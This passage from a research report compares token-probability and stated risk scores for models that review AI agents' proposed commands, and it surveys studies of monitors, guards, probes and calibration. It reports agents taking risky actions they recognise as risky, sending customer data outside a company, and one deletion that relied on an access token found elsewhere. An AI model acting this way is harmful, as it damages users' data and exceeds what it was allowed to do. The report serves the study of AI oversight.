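A reviewer with polarized scores will therefore be among the most repeatable, even if its scores are too crowded to set a strict threshold.

When the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, the token-probability score loses most of its consistency advantage, because the label probabilities then depend on the reasoning text, which can vary between runs. Greedy decoding doesn't fully fix this, because one different token early on can change all the text after it.

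### Changing the prompt around a fixed answer

Kim and Kang tested how changing only the prompt affects a token-probability score. They used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU), which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The scores were meant to predict whether the model's short answer was correct, which a program judged by comparing the answer with reference answers.

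Each model answered every question once, using a prompt from Tian and colleagues that asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. The answer, the stated probability and the correctness label then stayed fixed. Only the token-probability score changed. Because answers can be several tokens long, Kim and Kang used the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$c=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(a_t\mid C,\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\right)^{1/n}$$

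Here $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the tokens of the answer, and $C$ is the scoring context. In the "bare" context, the model received only the question and the word "Answer:". The second context moved "Answer:" from the prompt to the start of the model's reply. The third was the original prompt, from which the model had produced the answer. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations.

| Score | AUROC for correct answers | ECE |
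|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability, bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The stated probability ranked answers better than the token-probability score from a bare question, but worse than the token-probability score from the original prompt. AUROC for the token-probability score rose in all 20 combinations, so the new prompt must have changed the order of the answers, not just the size of the scores.

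The score with the better AUROC changed between the bare question and the original prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations. This counts only cases where the 95% intervals clearly favoured one score with the bare question and the other with the original prompt. Going by the averages alone, the better score changed in 13 combinations.

The token-probability score had almost the same ECE in both contexts. After the bare question, the score averaged 0.149 and was too low in 18 of 20 combinations, whereas in the original prompt it averaged 0.732 and was too high in all 20. Which context gave the lower ECE depended mainly on how often the model was right. The higher scores from the original prompt were closer to the accuracy in eight of the ten combinations where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%. Which of the two scores had the lower ECE also changed between contexts in 8 of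 the 20 combinations.

A correction fitted in one context can make scores worse in another. Kim and Kang fitted a flexible calibration curve to the scores from each context, then applied it to the same answers' scores in the other context. The average Brier score was about 0.32 in both directions, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a score of 0.5. When the curve came from the same context as the scores, the average was 0.20 for the bare question and 0.17 for the original prompt.

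The change in AUROC was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5 72B. It was smaller in base models, where the original prompt improved the ranking in only 9 of 20 combinations. However, three of the five base models often didn't follow the requested format, so Kim and Kang dropped most of those models' replies.

### Why a short instruction matters

Most of the change came from an instruction to give only a short guess. Adding that instruction to the question raised the token-probability score's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability as well made the scores higher but had almost no further effect on the ranking.

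This is probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right. A reviewer that opens with "This command would..." has the same problem.

The token-probability score also works best in the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang repeated the test with answers the models had given to the short instruction. The score's average AUROC was 0.775 with that instruction, 0.730 with the prompt that also asked for a probability, and 0.573 with the bare question.

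The main experiment can't show which score is more robust overall, because it kept the stated score fixed. In a separate test, Kim and Kang put different answers into the prompt and had the model state its confidence in each. On the trivia questions, the model's confidence in two correct forms of the same answer differed by 0.11 on average. Across all datasets, its confidence was only 0.06 higher for the reference answer than for a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 68% of these pairs it was at least as confident in the wrong answer.

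Stated scores are therefore also sensitive to wording. Two ways of writing the same deletion command might get different stated risks, although this experiment tested only answers to questions.

### What carries over to "safe" and "unsafe"

A safety verdict has fixed labels, so the most comparable part of the study is a multiple-choice test in which the models answered SciQ and MMLU questions with a letter. Compared with asking for only the letter, also asking for a probability changed the difference in AUROC between the two scores by 0.04 on average, and it never changed which score had the better AUROC. The difference in ECE changed by 0.07 on average, and the score with the better ECE clearly switched in one of the ten combinations.

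These averages include one outlier, Qwen3.5 9B. Its ECE changed by 0.34 on SciQ and 0.15 on MMLU, while ECE for the other four models never changed by more than 0.06. A company can't assume that its own reviewer will be as stable as those four.

Renormalizing over "safe" and "unsafe" should make a risk score less sensitive to changes in the prompt than free-text scores are, because it removes the effect of other ways the model could begin its answer. Chegini and colleagues' tests of QwQ-32B support this for safety labels, at least when the model doesn't reason first. In that setting, adding a request for confidence hardly changed recall at 1% false positives. When the model did reason first, the same change roughly doubled recall, so fixed labels don't keep the score consistent for a reviewer that reasons before answering.

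### Why earlier comparisons disagree

Earlier comparisons disagreed: Tian and colleagues favoured stated confidence, Ni and colleagues token probabilities, and Xiong and colleagues agreement among sampled answers. They were not comparing the same things, as the review of published methods by Kim and Kang makes clear:

| Study | What stated confidence competed with | Did that prompt also ask for confidence? |
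|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Share of the most common answer in ten samples | No |
| Xiong and colleagues | Agreement among sampled answers | Yes |
| Ni and colleagues | Average log probability of the answer's tokens | Yes |

Only Ni and colleagues used token probabilities directly. They also read them in the prompt that produced the answer, and Kim and Kang later found that such scores rank answers best when read there.

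*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) measured success in a way that gave token probabilities another advantage. The models could state only "certain" or "uncertain". The researchers sorted the token probabilities into the same two categories, using a threshold fitted on a fifth of the questions. They then counted how often "certain" went with a right answer and "uncertain" with a wrong one.

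On factual questions from Google searches, Llama 2 7B's token probabilities matched correctness 72.5% of the time, compared with 45.1% for its stated confidence. But the model answered only 29.6% of the questions correctly, so calling every answer uncertain would have matched 70.4% of the time. The threshold fitted to the token probabilities came close to this, marking 88% of the answers uncertain. Most of the token-probability score's advantage for this model therefore came from fitting the threshold to answers that were usually wrong, and the stated confidence was not fitted in this way.

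This also weakens the finding that token probabilities had a larger lead on less common questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's token probabilities matched correctness on 88.2% of those questions, but always answering "uncertain" would have matched on 86.8%. The advantage was larger on the Google questions, where token probabilities matched on 67.4%, compared with 57.7% for always answering "uncertain" and 52.5% for stated confidence. Ni and colleagues also found that token probabilities generally correlated more strongly with correctness when they didn't apply a threshold.

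These differences in method could explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it, because the studies also used different models and questions. Kim and Kang used the same confidence prompt as Tian and colleagues, yet in their tests stated probabilities had a higher average ECE than token probabilities. Kim and Kang tested small open-weight models and read the actual token probabilities. Tian and colleagues tested mostly large commercial models and compared stated probabilities with a count of sampled answers.

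### When a rating contradicts a comparison

If a reviewer writes the more probable of two labels, its renormalized token-probability score is above 0.5 exactly when its verdict is "unsafe", unless spelling variants interfere. A stated number can contradict the verdict, as when the reviewer writes "safe" and then puts the risk at 70%.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, studied a related contradiction in models that judge the quality of replies. A judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 and also compared replies in pairs. The ratings and comparisons conflicted when the higher-rated reply did not win, or when two equally rated replies did not tie. The equivalent for a risk reviewer would be rating a deletion and an email both 3 out of 5 and then calling the deletion riskier.

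The test used 10,800 pairs of replies to questions from two benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. To reduce conflicts, the researchers asked the judge for ratings on a 100-point scale and averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the one it wrote.

Comparisons could also contradict each other. A judge might prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, or rate A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. The original method compared each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the results differed. Most of the contradictions involved ties. The new method adds the probabilities from both orders before choosing. If the judge favours A by 0.6 to 0.3 in one order and B by 0.7 to 0.2 in the other, B now wins by 1.0 to 0.8.

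| Judge | Rating conflicts, before | Rating conflicts, after | Contradictory groups of four, before | Contradictory groups of four, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

Using the full distribution removed most contradictions among comparisons, but only 19% to 36% of the conflicts between ratings and comparisons. The remaining conflicts can't all be due to coarse ratings. A rating and a comparison come from different prompts, so some of these conflicts probably come from the sensitivity to prompts that Kim and Kang found.

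Accuracy improved less than consistency. Llama 3.1 70B's comparisons agreed with human-checked preferences 80.4% of the time before the change and 81.6% after. For the 3-billion-parameter model, agreement rose from 72.1% to 78.9%.

The formula in *TrustJudge* also needs care if someone wants to turn the ratings into risk scores. As printed, it applies the softmax to the rating probabilities themselves, not to logits. On a scale of 1 to 5, a judge that put all its probability on 5 would then produce a score of about 3.5. This compression matters little if the only aim is to compare replies, but it would badly distort a probability of harm.

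DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model tuned for reasoning, had rating conflicts in 58.8% of pairs when used as a judge, about twice the rate of Llama 3.1 8B. Using the full distribution lowered this only to 49.3%. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that training on maths had damaged the model's ability to judge, but they did not test this.

### Consistent and still miscalibrated

A reviewer that gives every command a risk score of 30 is perfectly consistent, but its scores are useless for choosing which commands to block. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem when models described risks in words. The researchers gave nine models 100 simulated probability estimates for an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The models then chose one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely"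 to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was.

The study tests how well models put a known probability into words, not whether they can estimate risk, since it used no real floods or patients. Each model received the same input ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0 to 0.9. Consistency was the share of response pairs that used the same phrase. If nine of the ten responses used the same phrase, 36 of the 45 pairs matched, for a consistency of 0.8.

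What the study calls calibration is not ECE. It measures whether stronger phrases go with higher probabilities and lowers the result for models that use few of the phrases:

$$\text{calibration}=\frac{J}{J_{\max}}\times\frac{\ln g}{\ln 7}$$

The first fraction is the share of pairs of cases with different phrases that are in the right order, with equal values counting half, and $g$ is the number of phrases the model used. Three phrases in perfect order would score only 0.56. Some of the results for likelihood were:

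| Model | Consistency | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

DeepSeek-R1 7B nearly always repeated its phrase, but its calibration was the same as if it had assigned two phrases to the cases at random. Qwen3 32B was much less consistent and much better calibrated. Raising the temperature made most models less consistent but slightly improved their calibration.

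GPT-5.4 did well on both measures for likelihood, so not every model has this problem. It also used the phrases much as experts do, with an average error of 0.08. But when it described how certain the estimates were, its consistency was still 1.00 and its calibration was only 0.37. The low calibration is partly due to what the phrases were compared with. It rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the spread of the estimates instead of a parameter of the simulation.

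Giving the models the underlying values didn't improve their phrases. An operator who already has a numerical risk score should therefore report the number instead of having a model put it into words.

### What a fair comparison has to report

Kim and Kang reviewed fifteen methods from twelve published comparisons. For four of the methods, the papers did not fully state what text came before the scored answer, and only seven methods came with code. The selection was targeted, so the review doesn't show how common such omissions are.

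Kim and Kang measured how much several choices changed the difference in ECE between the stated and token-probability scores. The same choices arise in tests of risk scores:

| Choice | What a risk-score study should report | Average change in the ECE difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring context | The full prompt, the chat format and the position of the label | 0.29 |
| Rule for the true outcome | Who or what decided that a case was harmful, and how | 0.01 to 0.18 |
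| Combining token probabilities | Which tokens count as each label, and whether the scores are renormalized | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| ECE calculation | The type of ECE and the bins | up to 0.03 |

Both scores must also refer to the same verdict on the same case. When Kim and Kang used the token probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer, the ECE difference changed by 0.05 after the bare question and by 0.22 in the original prompt.

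A comparison needs a ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE, because a change in the model's accuracy can reverse a result based on ECE alone. It also needs a confidence interval for the difference in performance between the two scores, calculated by repeatedly resampling the same cases for both. If the intervals from two plausible prompts don't favour the same score, the results don't show which score is better.

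Kim and Kang used greedy decoding and models that answered without reasoning, so their checklist omits some choices that matter for many reviewers. These include whether the model reasoned first, the number of runs per case, and the numerical precision. A study of stated risk should also report the exact question and scale.

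## How well do these scores work for an agent's proposed actions?

No published study appears to have compared token-probability and verbalized risk scores on the same proposed actions and checked both against what the actions did. Studies of agents usually measure one kind of score or neither. They judge whether an action was bad by comparing it with a reference answer, simulating its effects or asking another language model. These studies show where a reviewer of actions is likely to go wrong, but not which score is closer to the real chance of harm.

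The closest match is *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (2024). It tests ways for a model to flag an agent's trajectory, the record of its steps, so that a person can intervene. One method gives the model two lettered options and alerts the person if the probability of the option saying the trajectory is wrong exceeds a threshold. Another has the model state a probability that each step is correct. Both scores cover the same trajectories, but they are meant to predict whether the agent did the task correctly, not whether it caused damage.

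A further method in that comparison uses the entropy of the probability $p$ and flags a trajectory when the entropy is high:

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy peaks at $p=0.5$ and is the same for 0.82 and 0.18. A reviewer that relied on entropy would alert someone to a deletion it gave about a 50% chance of being wrong, but not to one it gave a chance close to 100%.

Many companies can't read the token probabilities of the agents they use. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) instead takes log probabilities from a small open-weight model. For agents from three model families, these log probabilities were better at ranking correct tool calls (commands that an agent sends to other programs) above wrong ones than the agents' stated assessments of their actions. They were also better than agreement between repeated runs, which is not very informative because the strongest agents propose nearly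 the same action every time.

This evidence favours token probabilities over stated assessments for ranking, although the two came from different models. The paper's measure of correctness is based on the call, its context and the tool's specification, so a deletion can count as correct even if it destroys the only copy of the records.

### Why actions are harder to rate than text

A reviewer of a chat reply can read the whole reply, but much of what makes a command dangerous lies outside its text. The PocketOS deletion, for example, depended on an access token that the agent had found elsewhere in the system. Harm can also come from a combination of steps. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends the contents to an outside address. Each step can look reasonable on its own, so a reviewer that scores one command at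 a time might pass both.

The NEXUS monitor checks the whole plan before anything runs. Each step in the plan lists the tool, its arguments, the permissions it needs, its type of side effect, and whether it is irreversible or touches sensitive data. NEXUS uses fixed rules to check for violations and a small statistical model to turn nine features of the plan into a risk score. That score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 1.3%, but the test used synthetic plans, and the same templates produced both the plans and their safety labels.

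The structure of a plan doesn't always show whether it is harmful. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with benign ones, NEXUS had an F1 of 59.1%, the same as the fixed rules without the risk score. The harmful and benign tasks often used the same tools, so nothing in the plans distinguished them. Hossain and colleagues did not run any of these plans to see what they would damage.

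In *AURA-EVAL*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when one condition around an action changes. They made controlled variations of 157 recorded agent interactions and asked 20 models to propose the next action, which was not run. A panel of three language models judged whether each proposed action was safe. In a validation test, a panel of five models agreed with human annotators on 66 of 84 actions.

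Removing the chance for anyone to review an action before it took effect was the most damaging change. It made models act unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases where they had acted safely in the original scenario. Increasing the number of people or things affected did so in 14 of 78 such cases. In one scenario, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but sent the same data once the user had approved this in advance and become unavailable. A reviewer can only take such conditions into account if its prompt mentions them.

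### Probability and severity

A 30% chance of losing order records is much worse than a 30% chance of losing a cache that a program can rebuild. The prompt "Rate the risk from 0 to 100" leaves unclear whether the number should reflect the chance of a loss, its size, or both. The label "unsafe" has the same problem, because an annotator may apply it to a likely minor loss or an unlikely disaster.

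Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, separate the probability $p$ that an action is wrong from its consequence $c$ if it is wrong, which is scored from 0 to 1. They multiply the two to get the expected harm $pc$. Their system then chooses whether to run the action, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person, based on the expected harm, the resources each check needs and whether the action is reversible.

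They tested this in a simulation with 6,000 trajectories of 20 actions each, repeated 20 times. The simulator assigned every action a failure probability and a consequence. It also assumed how well each check works, with human approval preventing 96% of failures. These are the results for four ways of deciding which actions to check, all with the same computing cost:

| Basis for choosing checks | Trajectories with a serious failure | Average total harm | Actions sent to a person |
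|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence of failure | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Probability × consequence | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

Without any checks, 32.8% of trajectories had a serious failure. Ranking by probability alone was the worst of the four methods, even though the probabilities were well calibrated. CASEL did about as well as the simple product on total harm and needed about 30% fewer human approvals.

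Ranking by consequence looks best in the first column partly because that column counts only failures above a certain severity. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues assumed the effects of the checks and gave every method noisy estimates of the true values. The simulation therefore shows which rule works well under those assumptions, but not whether a language model would estimate either quantity accurately.

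### Choosing an action and judging it

An agent's token probabilities also contain a number that is easy to confuse with a risk score. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ the proposed command and $q$ a question about its safety. The two probabilities are

$$P(a\mid h)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{unsafe}\mid h,a,q)$$

The probability that the agent writes a command is different from the probability that a model labels it unsafe. If the deletion command has ten tokens and the agent gives each one a probability of 0.98, the command has a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The reviewer's score for "unsafe" is also 0.82, but the agent's figure only measures how likely the agent is to write that exact command. A model can be almost certain to write a command that it would almost certainly call unsafe if asked.

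Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured how much an agent's choice of actions can differ from its judgment of their risk. They used ToolEmu, a test environment with 144 cases in which a language model simulates the tools, so no real system is affected. Several agents produced 934 trajectories, of which 328 risky ones remained after a model-based safety check, removal of near-duplicates and manual filtering.

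Each trajectory became three tests. In the knowledge test, the model read a short abstract description and answered whether the action was risky. One description resembles the deletion example: an agent with a nearly full disk deletes files without checking whether they are important. In the identification test, the model answered the same kind of question about the full trajectory. In the execution test, the model received the trajectory up to just before the risky action and continued as the agent. Another language model scored the continuation from 0 to 3 for safety, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

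| Model | Knows the risk | Spots it in the trajectory | Avoids it as the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Average of all nine models | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

The first two columns don't measure false alarms, because every trajectory was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would get 100%. The last column exaggerates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because Tang and colleagues picked situations in which an agent had already done something risky. But the same models faced the same situations in all three tests, and the drop from 78% to 13% is too large for these problems to explain. More capable models did not have a smaller gap between spotting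 a risk and avoiding it.

The models in that study are old, but newer ones also have trouble acting safely. In tests by Shang and colleagues, the frontier models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1, acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases where the request could be fulfilled safely and in 27–40% of cases where it could not. Models generally acted more safely when their written thoughts identified the danger, but about half of Llama 3.1 8B's actions were unsafe even when it had spelled out the likely consequences.

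These results support using a separate reviewer. Tang and colleagues used the same model as both agent and critic, and had it summarise each trajectory in abstract terms before critiquing the proposed actions. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test was 14% with no safety measures, 45% with safety instructions in the agent's prompt, and 69% with the critic. The study used the same simulated tools and model-based safety scoring as before.

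The critic gave a verdict and an explanation instead of a score, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of score works better. The scoring context probably matters here too, because the models recognised nearly every risk when given an abstract summary but missed about a fifth of them when given the full trajectory. A reviewer's risk score for the deletion might likewise change if the reviewer were given the sentence "the agent deletes records without checking for a backup" instead of twenty steps of logs.

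### Letting the agent stop

An agent can also act on its own doubts by quitting. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 cases. One prompt had no quit option, another mentioned that the agent could quit, and a third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Qwen3-32B, another language model, rated the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

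The bare option to quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average. The explicit instructions raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The effect of the explicit instructions varied greatly between models:

| Model | Safety, no quit option | Safety, explicit instructions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 11.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72.2% |
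| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0.0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. But by design, ToolEmu's instructions leave out details that matter for safety, so quitting is often the right choice. The experiment doesn't show how often an agent given the same prompt would quit during routine work.

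Quitting is an action the agent chooses, and it gives the operator no risk score. A company that finds its agent too cautious can reword the prompt, but it has no score threshold to adjust.

### Calibrated confidence for tool calls

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) studied the probability an agent assigns to its own tool call. They had three small Llama models write calls to 50 software services. To score each call, they multiplied the probabilities of its tokens, leaving out formatting. They counted a call as correct if it exactly matched the reference call in a synthetic dataset, and they didn't execute the calls.

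MICE reads out a preliminary version of the tool call from every layer of the model and measures how similar each is to the final call. A small classifier then combines these similarities with the call's probability to estimate whether the call is correct. The idea is that a call may be more reliable if it takes shape gradually over many layers than if it changes abruptly near the end.

To decide when to run a call, suppose a correct call is worth 1, a wrong one costs $k$, and doing nothing is worth 0. Running a call with confidence $c$ then has an expected value of $c-k(1-c)$, which is positive when

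$$c>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

If the penalty for a wrong call is 9, the agent should act only when its confidence is above 0.9. The table shows the calibration error, using a version of ECE without fixed bins, and the average value per call at this penalty. "Recalibrated" means the researchers replaced each probability with the share of correct calls among training examples with similar probabilities.

| Model | Error, raw probability | Error, recalibrated | Error, MICE | Value, raw probability | Value, recalibrated | Value, MICE |
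|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.184 | 0.041 | 0.040 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.229 | 0.050 | 0.032 | −0.58 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.312 | 0.036 | 0.041 | −1.53 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

When errors were heavily penalized, acting on the raw probability was worse than never calling a tool, which has a value of 0. Recalibration removed most of the calibration error but added no value, probably because hardly any calls reached a confidence of 0.9. MICE identified a few calls worth making. Its advantage over simple recalibration is therefore that it separates right calls from wrong ones better, though the gain was small at this level of risk.

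Subramani and colleagues chose the penalties themselves and did not test stated confidence. Their target was also whether a call matches the reference call, which differs from whether it causes harm. The user asked for disk space, so the deletion command could match the reference call exactly and still erase the records.

### Guards that learned from chat

Guard models do give a probability that something is unsafe, but most learned from prompts and replies. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested whether their confidence carries over to agents. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses, the guard Qwen3Guard 0.6B had an ECE between 2.1% and 9.3%. On ATBench, a benchmark of long agent trajectories labelled safe or unsafe, its ECE was 49.2%. Other guards also did badly there:

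| Guard | ECE on ATBench | F1 on ATBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 49.2% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 38.9% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 35.0% | 8.3% |
| AgentDoG 4B, trained on agent trajectories | 33.6% | 71.1% |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 7.9% | 66.4% |

Judging by their very low F1 scores, the first three guards probably labeled nearly all of the unsafe trajectories as safe. AgentDoG classified them much better, but its confidence was hardly more reliable. So good calibration on chat isn't evidence that a guard will be well calibrated on agents' actions, and training on trajectories doesn't guarantee good calibration either.

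To build UniGuard, Pham and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,000 public safety cases as conversations and agent trajectories. They then trained Qwen3Guard 0.6B to treat different versions of a case alike. For each version, they compared the guard's confidence with the average probability it gave the correct label on the other versions, and penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence. Without this penalty, F1 was almost the same but ECE was 26.4%, and temperature scaling reduced ECE only to 22.4%.

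The low ECE is encouraging, but the guard still makes many mistakes. If half of the ATBench trajectories were unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67%, about the same as UniGuard's. The outcomes are also benchmark labels, so the study doesn't show how often the trajectories would have caused damage.

UniGuard's probability comes from a small classifier attached to the model's hidden states, so it is neither a token-probability score nor a verbalized one. Pham and colleagues report no ECE for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the services did not return log probabilities. They could have asked both models for verbalized scores, but the comparison doesn't include any.

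### Probes for the risk of the next tool call

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. The probes used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features that people can inspect, such as one that responds to text about passwords.

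The risk levels came from keywords in recorded tool calls. Calls that looked something up were mostly labeled low risk, those that created or wrote something were labeled medium, and those that logged in, sent messages outside or ran dangerous commands were labeled high. No person or model judged the consequences of individual calls, and the researchers didn't run the calls to see what happened.

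The probes were right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. But most calls were low risk, so always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% and 86.7% of the time. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 of the three levels with equal weight, was only 0.64 and 0.62. The test results by level explain why:

| Actual level | GPT-OSS, correct | Gemma, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 of 876 | 807 of 870 |
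| Medium | 24 of 42 | 21 of 45 |
| High | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

Only about a third of the calls that the probes rated medium-risk were medium-risk. The errors on high-risk calls are more worrying, because the probes rated about a quarter of those calls low-risk (17 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 21 of 89 for Gemma). The risk probe also transferred poorly to another benchmark with different tools. Probes on the raw hidden states were more accurate on the original data, but Tatsat and Shater preferred the inspectable features because an auditor can see what set off a warning.

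Several of the strongest features for predicting risk were about passwords and logins, which are also among the keywords used to define high risk. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise those topics more than the consequences of an action.

### Should the system ask a person about the deletion?

The deletion's token-probability score of 0.82 is useful if company policy forbids unchecked deletions, but it doesn't measure the chance of losing the records or how harmful that loss would be. The verbalized score of 0.30 is more useful if the prompt asked for the probability of permanent loss, though the model had no information about whether this company has a backup.

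Neither score determines whether to ask someone until the company considers the costs. Let $L$ be the cost of the loss and $A$ the cost of interrupting a person who would reliably catch a bad deletion. If $s$ is an accurate probability of loss, asking is better than running the command when

$$sL>A,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>\frac{A}{L}$$

If losing the order records would cost $50,000 and an interruption costs $20, the system should ask whenever the risk is above 0.0004. Both scores are far above that, so the system should ask whichever one it uses. If the command would instead delete a cache that costs $40 to rebuild, the threshold is 0.5. The two scores would lead to different decisions, but the wrong decision would cost little.

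For severe and irreversible actions, it is difficult to decide which ones are safe enough to run without asking. A stated score that is a whole number from 0 to 100 can't represent a risk between 0 and 1%, so it can fall below 0.0004 only if it is zero. A token probability can be that small, but none of these studies shows that such small values match how often agents' actions cause harm. A company might therefore do better with a fixed rule that every deletion of business records needs a verified backup or a person's approval.

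Checking for the backup is also more informative than refining either score. If agents at a hundred companies proposed this deletion and thirty of the companies had no backup, a read-only command that reliably looks for a recent, usable copy would identify those thirty. Only their agents would need to interrupt anyone.
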